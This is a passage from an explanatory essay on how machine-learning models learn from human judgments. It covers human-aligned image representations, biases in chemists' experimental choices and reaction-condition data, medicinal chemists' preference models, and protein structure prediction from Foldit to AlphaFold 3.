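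A model that agreed with far fewer than 50% of human judgments would also probably learn poorly in practice. It would tend to place two dogs further apart than a dog and a truck. A classifier that compares new pictures with nearby examples would then fail badly unless someone programmed it to use the most distant examples instead.

Much of the left side of the U may come from one family of models. Sucholutsky and Griffiths report that all the BEiT models, which first learn by filling in hidden patches of images, combine very low alignment with high few-shot scores. The list includes four BEiT models, so they could make up most of the five least aligned models. Almost all the MobileNets, small networks designed to run on phones, have low-to-medium alignment and poor few-shot scores. The 491 models are therefore not independent tests, and the U could partly reflect which families are in the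 sample.

The most aligned models still did best in every comparison. BEiT shows that high alignment isn't necessary to do well, but Sucholutsky and Griffiths conclude that it is often sufficient. However, a correlation across existing models can't show that making a model more human-like will improve it, which has to be tested by retraining the model.

### Retraining on human similarity

In *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023) adjusted the representations of image models to fit human judgments from the THINGS dataset. The dataset contains 4.7 million odd-one-out choices by 12,340 people, based on photographs of 1,854 objects. The researchers kept the original network fixed and learned a linear transformation, which replaces each representation x with Wx + b. They chose the matrix W and the vector b so that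 similarities between the new representations would predict people's choices.

Their method predicts a choice with the same kind of formula as the reward model in the backflip study, using the similarities of the three pairs in place of the clips' scores. For example, if the similarity is 2 for a dog and a wolf, 1 for a dog and a bus, and 0 for a wolf and a bus, the predicted probability that people choose the bus as the odd one out is e² / (e² + e + 1), or about 67%.

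A "naive" version of the transformation, which does little more than fit the human choices, badly distorted the fine detail of the representation. For a version of CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, only 12.2% of photographs kept the same nearest neighbour. The researchers' alternative, gLocal, adds a penalty for changing which images are close together and another that keeps the transformation close to a simple rescaling. With gLocal, 76.3% of photographs kept their nearest neighbour.

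The table compares the two methods on a large CLIP model. The anomaly score is the chance that the model rates a random unusual image as more unusual than a random normal one.

| | Original | Naive | gLocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with human odd-one-out choices | 46.7% | 60.1% | 60.1% |
| Accuracy with five labelled examples per class | 67.7% | 47.6% | 69.9% |
| Anomaly score | 90.2% | 92.8% | 95.2% |

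The two transformed models match human judgments equally well, but one is 22 points more accurate than the other when learning from five examples. An alignment score therefore can't show whether retraining has helped or damaged a model.

The damage makes sense because three objects picked at random from THINGS usually have little in common, so people can choose by broad category. Their choices show that a gorilla belongs with other animals but reveal little about how to tell two breeds of terrier apart. The naive method's training does not reward keeping distinctions that the questions never test.

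If the mushroom club's members judge similarity by cap colour, a naive fit to their judgments could erase the differences between infrared scans that reveal the poison. A method like gLocal would probably keep more of these differences, since it preserves each mushroom's closest neighbours. But it would still arrange the broad groups by colour, which is a mistake if the important division is between poisonous and edible mushrooms.

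The gains from gLocal were largest on tests of broad categories. When the same CLIP model sorted photographs into 13 general groups, with different kinds of object in the training and test pictures, its accuracy rose from 65.3% to 71.9%. On the 100 narrower classes of CIFAR-100, it rose only from 72.2% to 73.0%. Two other CLIP models, trained on different collections of images and captions, became slightly worse on CIFAR-100 and on a test of textures. Models trained only on ImageNet improved on the broad groupings but hardly at all on the other few-shot tests. The researchers suspect that these models had never learned the concepts people use to organise objects, so a linear transformation could not bring those concepts out.

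As a control, they also trained gLocal on false choices, in which the odd one out was always an object that people had not picked. This either left the representation unchanged or made its performance substantially worse. The result doesn't support the U-shape, in which strong disagreement with people is as useful as strong agreement, though the false choices weren't a full reversal of human similarity.

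### Scaling up human judgments

The method that moved lizards away from plants and towards other animals is called AligNet. Muttenthaler and colleagues released it as a preprint in 2024 and published it in *Nature* in 2025. It works in four steps:

1. Fit a linear transformation of a large vision model to the THINGS choices, including how uncertain people were about each one. This is the teacher.
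2. Use the teacher's representation to sort ImageNet photographs into clusters.
3. Draw triplets with two photographs from one cluster and one from another, and have the teacher estimate the probability of each possible answer.
4. Retrain other models to match those probabilities, with a penalty for moving too far from their original settings.

The teacher matched 61.7% of human choices it hadn't seen. The highest achievable score was about 66.7%, because people disagree with each other. To test the retrained models, the researchers collected new odd-one-out choices from 473 people. On triplets from very different categories, the original models agreed with the majority between 36.1% and 57.4% of the time, and the retrained models between 65.7% and 68.6%. A typical participant agreed with the majority of the others 61.9% of the time. The retrained models can do better than a typical participant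 because they learned from many people's choices, which averages out individual quirks.

On triplets within a single category, the retrained models scored between 58.9% and 62.9%, below the human figure of 65.9%. The best of them had already scored 62.9% before retraining. As with gLocal, training on human judgments improved the broad arrangement of categories more than the details within them.

AligNet improved results on 32 of 40 one-example tests and raised accuracy on ImageNet-A for every model tested, by up to 9.5 percentage points. On a dataset of pet breeds, one model became 2.7 times as accurate with a single example per class. So when people understand the pictures well, a modest amount of human data can improve models already trained on enormous numbers of images.

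The teacher can produce any number of judgments, but all of them extend what people said about 1,854 objects, so the method would scale up a mistake those people shared just as well as an accurate judgment. Muttenthaler and colleagues warn that human judgment is "full of flaws" and that perfect alignment with it may not always be desirable in a technical system.

Training on other similarity data can help with other tasks. *DreamSim* (Fu, Tamir and colleagues, 2023) collected human similarity judgments of computer-generated images and used them to retrain existing models. *When Does Perceptual Alignment Benefit Vision Representations?* (Sundaram, Fu and colleagues, 2024) found that training on such judgments improved counting, outlining objects and estimating depth, among other tasks, but did not help with every task.

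A model that predicts similarity judgments better may not predict other human behaviour better. In *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2023) asked 91 people to deliver pictured gifts to one of two dinosaurs and to work out from feedback what each dinosaur liked, such as metallic objects. Another 82 people learned which of two pictures would earn the larger reward. The researchers then tried to predict both groups' choices from the representations of 86 models.

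Retraining did not consistently improve the models' predictions of people's choices, whether it used gLocal, DreamSim or Harmonization, which trains a network to rely on the same parts of an image as people do. DreamSim made the predictions worse. Harmonization and gLocal made the models more accurate at the tasks on average. However, Demircan and colleagues had built the hidden rules from the same THINGS choices that gLocal uses in training, so gLocal's improvement may not carry over to other tasks.

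### More accurate but less human-like

Whether better models are more human-like depends on which human judgments they are compared with. In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?*, Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues (2025) applied this comparison to 25 photographs, each with 24 kinds of distortion at five strengths. They measured how far each distortion moved a photograph in the representations of vision transformers, a widely used type of image model, and compared the results with human ratings of how the distortions affected the photographs. Larger models matched the ratings less closely, as did models trained more times on each image. Models that classified images more accurately also matched the ratings less closely, and this pattern was consistent.

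The poorer match between better classifiers and people's ratings of distorted images is not a serious concern. A blurred photograph of a dog still shows a dog, so a good classifier should ignore the blur even if a person would find it ugly. Demircan and colleagues found the opposite trend in their learning tasks, where larger models and those trained on more images predicted people's choices better. Their tasks depended on what an object was, while the distortion ratings depended on how the picture looked.

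A model can also match human similarity judgments closely after learning only very crude distinctions. Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, trained networks to sort ImageNet photographs into as few as eight classes. They created the eight classes by splitting the photographs in half along each of the three directions in which an existing model's representations varied most. This gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 groups and at most three bits of information per label.

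A network trained on eight classes derived from CLIP matched the THINGS judgments better than every pretrained model in the comparison, including CLIP and DINOv3, a large model trained without labels. It also represented 82% of the objects in a more human-like way than the same kind of network trained on the usual 1,000 classes. Networks trained with these broad classes on about 1% of the photographs still matched people's judgments better than a 1,000-class network trained on all of them.

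The eight classes can't be arbitrary, since groups based on raw pixel values worked poorly. But a network trained on eight classes based on whether something is natural or artificial, large or small, and usually indoors or outdoors also matched human similarity judgments better than the 1,000-class network. Mehta and Bonner point out that fine-grained recognition needs further learning. Agreement with the THINGS judgments mostly reflects whether a model separates animals from food and vehicles, and a model can do this very well without being able to recognise a particular species or disease.

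Human-like categories may make a model easier to understand even when they don't improve its accuracy. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, asked people to work out which visual features six models had learned. People found this easier for models whose broad categories resembled human ones, whereas a model's performance on other tasks made no consistent difference. Six models are too few to establish a general rule, but understanding a model could matter most when people can't check its answers.

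### Similarity depends on context

All these retraining methods give each picture a fixed position, so the similarity between two pictures can't change with context, as it does when people judge it. In *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026) give the example of a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. With no other information, a standard model picks the dog as the odd one out, because the others are vehicles. When the context is a picture of a deer, people pick the canoe, because the other two pictures contain animals.

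The method uses the context picture to change how much each feature counts. In a simplified version, the dog scores 1 for "animal" and 0 for "vehicle", the canoe 0 and 1, and the cart 1 on both. If the features count equally, the cart is equally similar to the dog and the canoe. If the context picture is a deer, and it doubles the weight of "animal" and halves that of "vehicle", the cart has a similarity of 2 to the dog and 0.5 to the canoe. In the actual method, the model learns which weights to use for each context from about a million examples.

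This improved predictions for every model tested. One AligNet model was 57.1% accurate before further training. Its accuracy rose to 59.5% with a transformation that ignored context and to 68.5% with one that used it, so context still helped after AligNet's training.

Born and colleagues' test design probably contributes to the size of this gain. In the original experiment, people saw a central picture and chose the two most similar to it from eight others. The researchers turned each trial into triplets by combining the two chosen pictures with one that the person had rejected, and counted the rejected picture as the odd one out. A model given the central picture can therefore do well by finding the picture least like it, while a model without it has to guess the basis for the person's choices. The researchers acknowledge that this method assumes the two chosen pictures are more similar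 to each other than to the rejected one.

Context helps when people can already see the relevant feature and only need to know that it matters. For example, anyone comparing a horse-drawn cart with a deer can notice the horse. But when Chi, Feltovich and Glaser told novices to group physics problems by how they would solve them, the novices still grouped them by objects such as ramps and springs.

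## Chemical experiments chosen by chemists

Whether a chemical mixture forms crystals doesn't depend on what the chemist expected, so mistaken beliefs can't corrupt the labels. But if chemists make only familiar mixtures, the data will lack results for unfamiliar ones, just as a mushroom club that picks only brown caps collects no data on other colors.

In *Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data hinder exploratory inorganic synthesis*, Jia, Lynch and colleagues (2019) looked for this problem in their own field. They study crystals called amine-templated metal oxides. To make one, a chemist heats a metal compound with water and an organic molecule called an amine in a sealed vessel. The attempt counts as a success if it yields a crystal at least about 0.01 mm across, big enough for X-rays to reveal its structure.

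### Popular ingredients and familiar recipes

The main public database of crystal structures contained 5,010 of these compounds, made with 415 different amines. Seventy of the amines (17%) appeared in 79% of the structures. These 70 averaged 56 structures each, compared with three for the others. Jia and colleagues think that chemists choose amines they know from papers, supervisors or their own earlier work, so each success with a popular amine leads chemists to use it more.

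Published structures don't show which conditions chemists tried without success, so the team also went through old laboratory notebooks. Three students had attempted 557 reactions over three years to make one family of these compounds, the vanadium borates. They ran almost all the reactions at pH 8, the value in the published recipe that inspired the work.

Chemists may favor some amines because they work better. To test this, Jia and colleagues bought 55 amines, of which 27 were popular, 16 were unpopular and 12 did not appear in the database. Prices did not differ significantly between the groups. For each amine, a computer drew ten recipes at random, varying the pH from 1 to about 8.5 and the amount of amine from 0.5 to 10 millimoles. Values near the published recipe were the most likely to be drawn, and all other conditions stayed fixed. The students who ran the reactions and scored the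 crystals did not know which amines were popular.

At least one recipe worked for 17 of the 27 popular amines (63%) and for 21 of the 28 others (75%). With so few amines, the two groups may still differ in how well they work. The reported standard errors are 9 and 8 points, so a 95% interval for the difference runs from 12 points in favour of the popular amines to 36 points in favour of the others. But even a 12-point advantage would poorly explain why the popular amines have 18 times as many published structures each.

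The students' preferred pH was sensible, since reactions were more likely to succeed at a higher pH. But reactions could also succeed over a wide range of lower values, which the students had hardly tried.

### Fewer reactions, better predictions

Jia and colleagues then trained models to predict whether a reaction would succeed. One training set held 467 reactions that people had chosen, including the failures, and the other held 370 random ones. Both covered the same 37 amines. They tested the models on 110 reactions, using ten random recipes for each of 11 amines that were in neither training set.

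| | Human-chosen reactions | Random reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 467 | 370 |
| Accuracy | 69% | 79% |
| AUC | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Successes correctly predicted (recall) | 46% | 85% |

AUC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen success a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, so random guessing would get 0.5. Only 41 of the test reactions succeeded, so always predicting failure would have been 63% accurate. The model trained on human choices was just six percentage points more accurate.

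One reason is that a model can't learn the effect of something that hardly varies. pH was among the five most informative features in the random data but not among the top 20 in the human-chosen data. If a model fits a straight line to the effect of pH, the standard error of the slope is approximately

σ / (s√n),

where n is the number of reactions, s is the standard deviation of their pH and σ is the scatter in outcomes that pH doesn't explain. The distribution behind the random recipes has a standard deviation of about 1.7. Suppose that chemists run 96% of their reactions at pH 8 and the rest at pH 7. The standard deviation is then about 0.2, and they would need some 29,000 reactions to measure the effect of pH as precisely as 370 random ones would.

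The chemists' choices also hid the role of some properties of the amines, such as whether they contain rings. When Jia and colleagues scrambled the information about these properties, the model trained on random reactions became less accurate, but the model trained on the chemists' reactions did not, because it had never learned to use them.

The two models disagreed on 23 test reactions. The model trained on human choices predicted failure for all 23 and was wrong about 16. Jia and colleagues connect these overly negative predictions with loss aversion, people's tendency to avoid options that might fail. However, a lack of data at pH 4 is not in itself a reason to expect failure there, and the learning method probably contributed.

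For each training set, the best model predicted a reaction's outcome by a vote among the most similar training reactions, its "nearest neighbours". The model trained on human-chosen reactions used two neighbours and the other used five. For a test reaction at pH 4, most of the human-chosen neighbours are at pH 8, so their outcomes are a poor guide and may well conflict. With two neighbours, a conflict is a tie, which the software counts as a failure by default, so the model predicts success only when both neighbours succeeded.

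Jia and colleagues' supplementary tables support this explanation. With two neighbours, the model trained on random data also found only 46% of successes, and its accuracy was 71%, barely higher than that of the model trained on human choices. With five neighbours, the model trained on human choices was no longer pessimistic. It predicted 53 successes, one more than the model trained on random data, but only 20 were correct, compared with 35. The chemists' choices made it harder to tell successes from failures, and whether this led to pessimism depended on the method.

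### How far the comparison can be trusted

The test favoured the random training set because the test recipes came from the same distribution. Those recipes also used fixed amounts of the other ingredients, whereas the students had varied at least the amount of vanadium compound, so some of what the students explored was no help on the test. A chemist who intends to keep working near pH 8 would want a test on reactions of that kind, which the study doesn't include. The random test is more relevant to someone looking for new compounds under unfamiliar conditions.

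The numbers are also small. If the two models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 7 would occur by chance about 9% of the time. (The supplementary tables imply a split of 16 to 5, which would occur about 3% of the time.) Neither percentage is adjusted for the fact that Jia and colleagues report the best of seven learning methods for each training set. Three of the seven were more accurate when trained on the human-chosen reactions, but none of those three beat always predicting failure.

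A further laboratory test had mixed results. Jia and colleagues gave both models 10,000 random recipes for each of the 11 test amines, and the models agreed on 81% of them. For each amine, the team then ran the ten reactions that each model most confidently predicted would succeed and the other predicted would fail. For the two amines where both models made such predictions, the model trained on human choices did better, with 16 successes out of 20 compared with 12.

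For six other amines, only the model trained on random reactions predicted successes where the other model predicted failures. Of these 60 reactions, 26 worked (43%), not much better than the 37% success rate of the random recipes in the original test. For two of the six amines, only one reaction in ten succeeded, so the other model was mostly right about them. But all six amines produced at least one crystal, and a chemist exploring new compounds needs only one success to make a discovery.

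### Choosing experiments at random

Weighting rare examples more heavily can sometimes correct for a skewed sample. If acidic recipes make up 1% of the training data but 20% of the reactions a chemist cares about, each one can count 20 times. But in a set of 467 reactions, everything the model learned about acidic conditions would depend on about five of them. Weighting can't help if the data contains no acidic recipes. Medicine has a similar problem when doctors learn the outcome only for patients they chose to test.

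Jia and colleagues therefore recommend that chemists collect data by listing all the options, ruling out those that are impossible, unsafe or too expensive, and drawing experiments at random from the rest. This stops chemists from defaulting to familiar recipes, but people still decide what goes on the list and how likely each option is to be drawn. Connor Coley, a chemist at MIT, told Chemistry World that the team had arguably "traded one form of bias for another". Lee Cronin of the University of Glasgow doubted that the result would apply to new types of reaction, which can't be reached by gradually adjusting a quantity such as pH.

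Schrier and Norquist, two of the study's leaders, later claimed more modestly in *Rolling the dice again* that random choice is "better than relying on humans", though not the best way to build a dataset. Better-designed sampling could cover the same range with fewer experiments.

### Predicting what chemists use

A model can also learn chemists' habits directly if it is trained on published reaction conditions to recommend conditions for other reactions. In *Machine Learning May Sometimes Simply Capture Literature Popularity Trends* (2022), Beker, Roszak and colleagues tested this on the Suzuki coupling, a reaction that uses a palladium catalyst to join two molecules. The chemist must choose a solvent and a base, among other things. Beker and colleagues collected 16,748 published examples and trained neural networks to predict both choices from the molecules being joined. They compared the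 networks with a rule that ignores the molecules and always suggests the most popular options.

| Published choice is | Popularity rule | Best standard network |
|---|---|---|
| the first suggestion for the base (7 types) | 76.8% | 80.6% |
| among the first three for the base | 93.8% | 94.4% |
| the first suggestion for the solvent (6 types) | 29.8% | 51.7% |
| among the first three for the solvent | 75.5% | 81.2% |

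More advanced networks did not improve much on this. Beker and colleagues conclude that the models offer no meaningful predictions of the best conditions. That seems too harsh for the first solvent suggestion, where the network beat the popularity rule by 22 points. But the score measures agreement with the solvent a chemist used, which may have been chosen because it was at hand, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that the model had found the best one.

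Published data make it hard to separate the two. Only 1,037 of the reactions, about 6%, joined the same molecules under different conditions. The rest allow no direct comparison, and a solvent may be unreported because nobody tried it. Beker and colleagues tried a statistical correction that treats unreported conditions as untested instead of unsuitable, but it didn't solve the problem. Patents have similar gaps. *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation*, a 2025 review, notes that they contain too many successes and few failed experiments.

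Companies can avoid some of these problems by using their own notebooks, but their chemists have habits too. Genheden, Mårdh and colleagues (2022), in *Prediction of the Chemical Context for Buchwald‐Hartwig Coupling Reactions*, trained models on notebooks from the drug company AstraZeneca. For about 90% of reactions, the conditions the chemists had used were among the models' first three suggestions. But the models need regular retraining because chemists' choices change over time, even though the underlying chemistry doesn't. Some of these changes are improvements, made as better reagents become available.

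### Preferences of medicinal chemists

Drug companies also rely on chemists' judgment to decide which molecules are worth pursuing. For *Extracting medicinal chemistry intuition via preference machine learning* (2023), Choung, Vianello and colleagues asked 35 chemists at Novartis to choose between pairs of molecules and collected over 5,000 answers. As in the backflip study, the researchers used the answers to train a reward model that scores each molecule.

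Two trial rounds measured how far the chemists agreed, using a statistic called kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa between different chemists was 0.4 in the first round and 0.32 in the second. Since chance agreement on two options is about 50%, two chemists agreed on roughly 70% and 66% of the questions. If all the chemists shared one preference and departed from it independently, these rates would mean that each followed it about 80% of the time. When chemists saw the same pair again, kappa with their own earlier answers was 0.6 and 0.59, so some of the disagreement came from inconsistency rather than differences in taste.

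Choung and colleagues considered this enough agreement to treat the chemists as a single judge, and in the main study they asked only one chemist about each pair. The model's AUC rose from 0.6 with 1,000 answers to over 0.74 with 5,000 and was still rising, so the model had clearly learned something the chemists shared.

The study doesn't show whether the chemists chose well, because it doesn't compare the model's scores with how candidates later performed. The question was deliberately vague, and chemists had to say which of two molecules they would follow up at an early stage without any data on how either behaved in the body. The model's scores separated approved drugs from molecules that a computer had assembled from all possible combinations of atoms, but the drugs were much larger, which may account for part of the difference. Recognising what a drug usually looks like is also much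 easier than picking the better of two plausible candidates.

The scores also became unreliable when Choung and colleagues used them to design new molecules. If the design program pushed a score beyond the range seen in training, it produced odd or chemically invalid molecules, so they found it useful to stop before that point. Novartis uses the model to filter large numbers of candidates, where a rough guide to chemists' taste can save a lot of time. But such a filter also determines which molecules get made and tested, so a prejudice the chemists share could later leave a gap in the experimental data.

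### Automated experiments

Beker and colleagues argue that robots should run the same reactions under many conditions, so that models can compare good conditions with bad ones. Martin Burke, a co-author, helped lead a search of this kind for the Suzuki coupling. According to ChemistryViews' *Conditions for Suzuki-Miyaura Coupling Optimized with Machine Learning*, the team chose 11 pairs of molecules to represent the full variety of such pairs, along with three solvents, two bases, seven catalyst systems and two temperatures, which gave 84 sets of conditions and 924 possible reactions. The team used the results of each round of experiments to choose the next.

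Careful sampling can cover more options than a chemist would normally test. *Frugal Sampling Strategies for Navigating Complex Reaction Spaces* describes a Suzuki experiment with 24 catalysts, eight solvents and two bases, or 384 combinations, on a plate with room for 96 reactions. The team usually used potassium carbonate as the base, but they expected it to damage one of the ingredients, so they added an organic base for this experiment. The organic base consistently worked better, so the chemists' knowledge was still useful here.

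The largest recent comparison between published advice and automated experiments comes from the drug company Roche. Ahlbrecht, Lutz and colleagues (2026), in *Which Reaction Conditions Work on Drug-Like Molecules?*, analysed 66,000 reactions of 42 types. Some pairs of molecules are much harder to join than others, so they compared each result with others for the same pair, using the z-score

z = (x − μ) / σ.

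Here x is the percentage of product, μ is the average for that pair and σ is the standard deviation. If most attempts fail and the average is 5% with a standard deviation of 10 points, a result of 30% has a z-score of 2.5. If the average is 60% with a standard deviation of 25 points, a result of 80% has a z-score of only 0.8.

The Buchwald–Hartwig reaction uses palladium to attach a nitrogen-containing molecule to a ring. Molecules called ligands bind to the palladium and change how it behaves. The team compared the best ligands for this reaction with recommendations from its earlier analysis of the literature. Only one ligand was in the top three on both lists for the same kind of ingredient. In one group of reactions, the ligand that Roche's chemists had used most often ranked eighth. For the Suzuki coupling, the results were closer to published advice.

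The Roche data are not a random sample either. Chemists mostly sent in reactions that had already failed under standard conditions, which makes those conditions look worse than they are. People also still design the plates and leave out some reagents because of cost. Ahlbrecht and colleagues point out both problems.

They also tried their recommendations on two new and deliberately difficult reactions, using one plate based on the z-scores, one on an existing AI model and one on the literature. In the first reaction, only the z-score plate yielded any product, and the conversion was partial. In the second, all three plates failed.

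## Protein folding: human intuition, experimental data and built-in geometry

Medicinal chemists usually have an opinion about a molecule when they see it drawn, but biologists can't tell the shape of an unfamiliar protein by looking at its sequence. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and biologists write its sequence as a string of letters, using a different letter for each of the 20 common kinds. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape, and what the protein does depends on that shape. Structure prediction means using the sequence to work out where the atoms end up.

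Amino acids far apart in a protein's chain often end up next to each other, and the chain could fold in far too many ways for anyone to consider them all. Even a small protein has about 1,000 degrees of freedom, such as the angles at which the chain twists. If each had only two settings, there would be 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible shapes, a number with 302 digits. The labels therefore come from experiments. In X-ray crystallography, researchers grow crystals of a protein and work out its shape from how the crystals scatter X-rays. Determining one structure can take months or years. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that structures had been determined for around 100,000 unique proteins, compared with billions of known sequences.

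### Repairing proteins in Foldit

People can still help, because they are good at repairing a shape that a computer has got partly wrong. The biochemist David Baker and his colleagues had a program called Rosetta that searches for a protein's shape. Volunteers ran it on home computers, where a screensaver showed the protein folding. Baker recalls in the interview *Protein designer David Baker* that volunteers began writing in to say they could do better. The online game Foldit let them try folding proteins themselves.

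Players usually start with a badly folded protein. They can pull on it, rotate parts of it or run automatic tools that tidy up the details. The game highlights atoms that are too close together, holes in the interior and water-repelling parts that should be buried but stick out. It gives higher scores to shapes for which Rosetta calculates lower energy, because a protein's real shape almost always has less energy than the alternatives. Players therefore don't have to know whether the shapes they propose are right.

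In 2010, the game's developers compared the top-scoring players' solutions with Rosetta's automated results on ten proteins whose structures were not yet public. They measured the error by laying the predicted shape over the true one and calculating

r.m.s.d. = √(Σ dᵢ² / N),

where dᵢ is the distance between the predicted and true positions of amino acid i, and N is the number of amino acids. The unit is the ångström (Å), and a carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide. The players did better on five proteins and about as well on three. Rosetta had the smaller error on the other two, but its answers were still basically wrong.

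In the players' clearest win, their error was 1.4 Å and Rosetta's was 4.5 Å. The starting shape had two neighbouring strands in the wrong order. To swap them, a player had to unravel much of the protein, which temporarily worsened the score. Players kept going because they could see where the move would lead. Rosetta sometimes began the swap but discarded the half-finished shapes because their energy was too high.

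Only 8% of players managed this swap, so a majority vote, like those used to label photographs, would have kept the strands in the wrong order. Foldit picked solutions by their scores, so a few good players could produce the right answer even when most players were wrong.

This depends on having a reliable score and a reasonable starting point. Players often struggled when they began with a fully stretched-out chain. *Building de novo cryo-electron microscopy structures collaboratively with citizen scientists* describes a case in which players who had only computer-generated models to work from never got close to the real structure. Players found the structure when the researchers added a density map, an experimental image that shows roughly where the protein's atoms lie.

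The game's best-known success also relied on experimental data. In *High-resolution structure of a retroviral protease folded as a monomer* (2011), Gilski, Kazmierczyk and colleagues had good crystals of an enzyme from a virus that causes an AIDS-like disease in monkeys. They needed an approximate model to get from the X-ray pattern to a structure, but every model they tried failed, including an earlier structure of a form of the same enzyme. Foldit players produced over a million new models from that structure, and one worked. Its main improvement was in a flexible loop called the flap. The researchers could then check the refined structure against the X-ray data, so they didn't have to trust the players' judgment or Rosetta's energy formula.

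Later successes were partly due to the software. *Determining crystal structures through crowdsourcing and coursework* found that players with experimental density maps built models at least as well as trained crystallographers, but attributed part of this to Foldit's more complete energy formula. In *Reconstructing biological molecules with help from video gamers*, players worked on 58 published structures and submitted about 80,000 solutions for each. Most of the winners interviewed combined manual changes with automated tools, but a few used only scripts and tools.

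### Designing RNA in Eterna

Eterna sets the reverse problem for RNA, a molecule related to DNA. As Rowles (2013) explains in *Power to the people*, players see a target shape and a string made up only of the RNA letter A. They change letters until the string should fold into the target. The computer gives immediate feedback by estimating which shape has the lowest energy. According to *Crowdsourced RNA design discovers diverse, reversible, efficient, self-contained molecular switches*, these estimates are imperfect, so the project also makes the players' designs in a laboratory and measures how they behave.

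Players soon competed with the specialists' algorithms. Developers had mostly tested earlier algorithms on simple shapes, and *EternaBrain* describes how Eterna's puzzles exposed the algorithms' gaps. The EternaBrain project then used players' moves and strategies to automate RNA design. Players also redesigned the RNA of the ribosome, which builds proteins in cells. *Community science designed ribosomes with beneficial phenotypes* reports that their versions outperformed computationally predicted designs.

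Foldit players could likewise save their strategies as small programs called "recipes", which are the subject of *Algorithm discovery by protein folding game players* (2011). For a model that learns from people, such strategies are probably more useful than players' guesses about the final answer. A strategy only has to provide a promising next step, and bad steps can be rejected using the energy score or laboratory tests.

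### What AlphaFold 2 learned from

Jumper and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 with labels from the Protein Data Bank, a public collection of experimentally determined structures, rather than from players.

It also used clues from evolution. Many species have slightly different versions of the same protein. Suppose a positively charged amino acid sits next to a negatively charged one, and their attraction helps hold the protein together. If a mutation reverses one charge, the protein may work poorly until another mutation reverses the other. Over time, the two positions tend to change together, even if they are 80 letters apart in the string. So when researchers line up related sequences, a correlation between two columns suggests that those two amino acids touch.

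Earlier programs calculated these correlations with fixed formulas. During AlphaFold 2's training, Jumper and colleagues instead hid or altered some letters in the aligned sequences and had the network predict the originals, which encouraged it to learn the correlations itself. AlphaFold 2's accuracy drops substantially with fewer than about 30 related sequences, and having more than about 100 adds little.

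Much of the training data came from the model's own predictions. The team trained a first version, used it to predict structures for about 350,000 sequences, and kept the confident predictions. They then trained the final version from scratch, drawing 75% of its examples from these predictions and 25% from experimental structures in the Protein Data Bank. This made the model considerably more accurate, although training on experimental structures alone also gave high accuracy. Training on its own predictions could have reinforced the model's mistakes, but the team made the task harder the second time by showing the network only parts of proteins and fewer related sequences.

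### Geometry built into the network

For a protein with N amino acids, AlphaFold 2 keeps an N × N table called the pair representation. Each entry is a list of numbers describing how two amino acids relate, including how far apart they probably are. The table for a protein of 100 amino acids has 10,000 entries, and they have to be consistent with each other. If amino acid A is 5 Å from B and B is 6 Å from C, then A and C can't be more than 11 Å apart.

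To help with this, the network updates the entries in triangles. In simplified form, one of these updates is

z(i, j) ← z(i, j) + Σₖ a(i, k) · b(j, k),

where z(i, j) is the entry for amino acids i and j, and the network computes a and b from the entries that link each of them to a third amino acid, k. What it has worked out about A–B and B–C can therefore change its estimate for A–C. The update doesn't force the distances to be consistent, but it makes consistency much easier to learn.

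The structure module then turns the table into a shape. It treats each amino acid as a rigid piece with its own position and orientation. All the pieces start at the same point, and the network moves them step by step. At first, it may break the links between neighbours in the chain, so that every part of the protein can move at once. The module also has rotational symmetry built in. If f is one of its updates and R is a rotation, then

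f(Rx) = Rf(x),

so turning the protein before the update gives the same result as turning it afterwards. Without this property, a network would have to learn that a protein is still the same protein after someone turns it around.

Jumper and colleagues entered AlphaFold 2 in CASP14, the 2020 round of a contest held every two years. Entrants predict structures that experimenters have recently determined but not yet published, so nobody can look up the answers. AlphaFold 2's median error for the protein backbone was 0.96 Å, less than the width of a carbon atom, while the next best method's was 2.8 Å. (These figures leave out the worst-fitting 5% of each structure.)

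### Taking the geometry out again

AlphaFold 2's success fits Sucholutsky and Griffiths's view that models in this field need geometric biases. Jumper and colleagues credit "a physical and geometric inductive bias" with helping the network learn efficiently from limited data. But AlphaFold 3 did well without some of that geometry.

In *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) replaced the structure module with a diffusion module. In training, a program adds random noise to the true positions of the atoms, and the network learns to recover them. To predict a new structure, the network starts with pure noise and removes the noise in stages. The module trains on randomly rotated copies of each structure instead of having rotational symmetry built in. AlphaFold 3 was more accurate than an earlier AlphaFold on single proteins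 and on groups of proteins, and could also handle DNA, RNA and small molecules.

A network can therefore learn rotational symmetry from examples. Built-in symmetry is unusually easy to replace with data, because a program can generate any number of correctly labelled, rotated copies of a known structure. Abramson and colleagues had already found that removing most of the complexity of AlphaFold 2's structure module reduced accuracy only modestly. This is better evidence than comparing the two finished systems, which also differ in their training data and much else.

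AlphaFold 3 kept most of the other geometry. It processes the pair representation in largely the same way as before, with the same number of blocks (48). The diffusion module created a new problem by generating plausible structure in parts of proteins that have no fixed shape. To reduce this, Abramson and colleagues added structures predicted by an earlier version of AlphaFold to the training data, so AlphaFold 3 learned partly from a model with more built-in geometry.

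It also makes errors that AlphaFold 2's design helped to prevent. In tests on proteins bound to small molecules, 4.4% of its predictions had the wrong handedness, like a left glove in place of a right one. A likely cause is that the network now places each atom freely and has to learn the rules of chemistry from examples. The loss of rotational symmetry is probably not the cause, because rotating a molecule doesn't change its handedness.

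*SimpleFold* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025), from Apple, went further. It removed the pair representation and triangle updates as well as the rotational symmetry, leaving a general-purpose network much like those used for text and images. Instead of aligned sequences, it uses a protein language model, which has learned patterns from a huge number of individual sequences. The older ESMFold also uses one but keeps the pair representation. The table shows average TM-scores, which measure how well the overall shapes match, with 1 for a perfect match. CAMEO22 is another set of test proteins.

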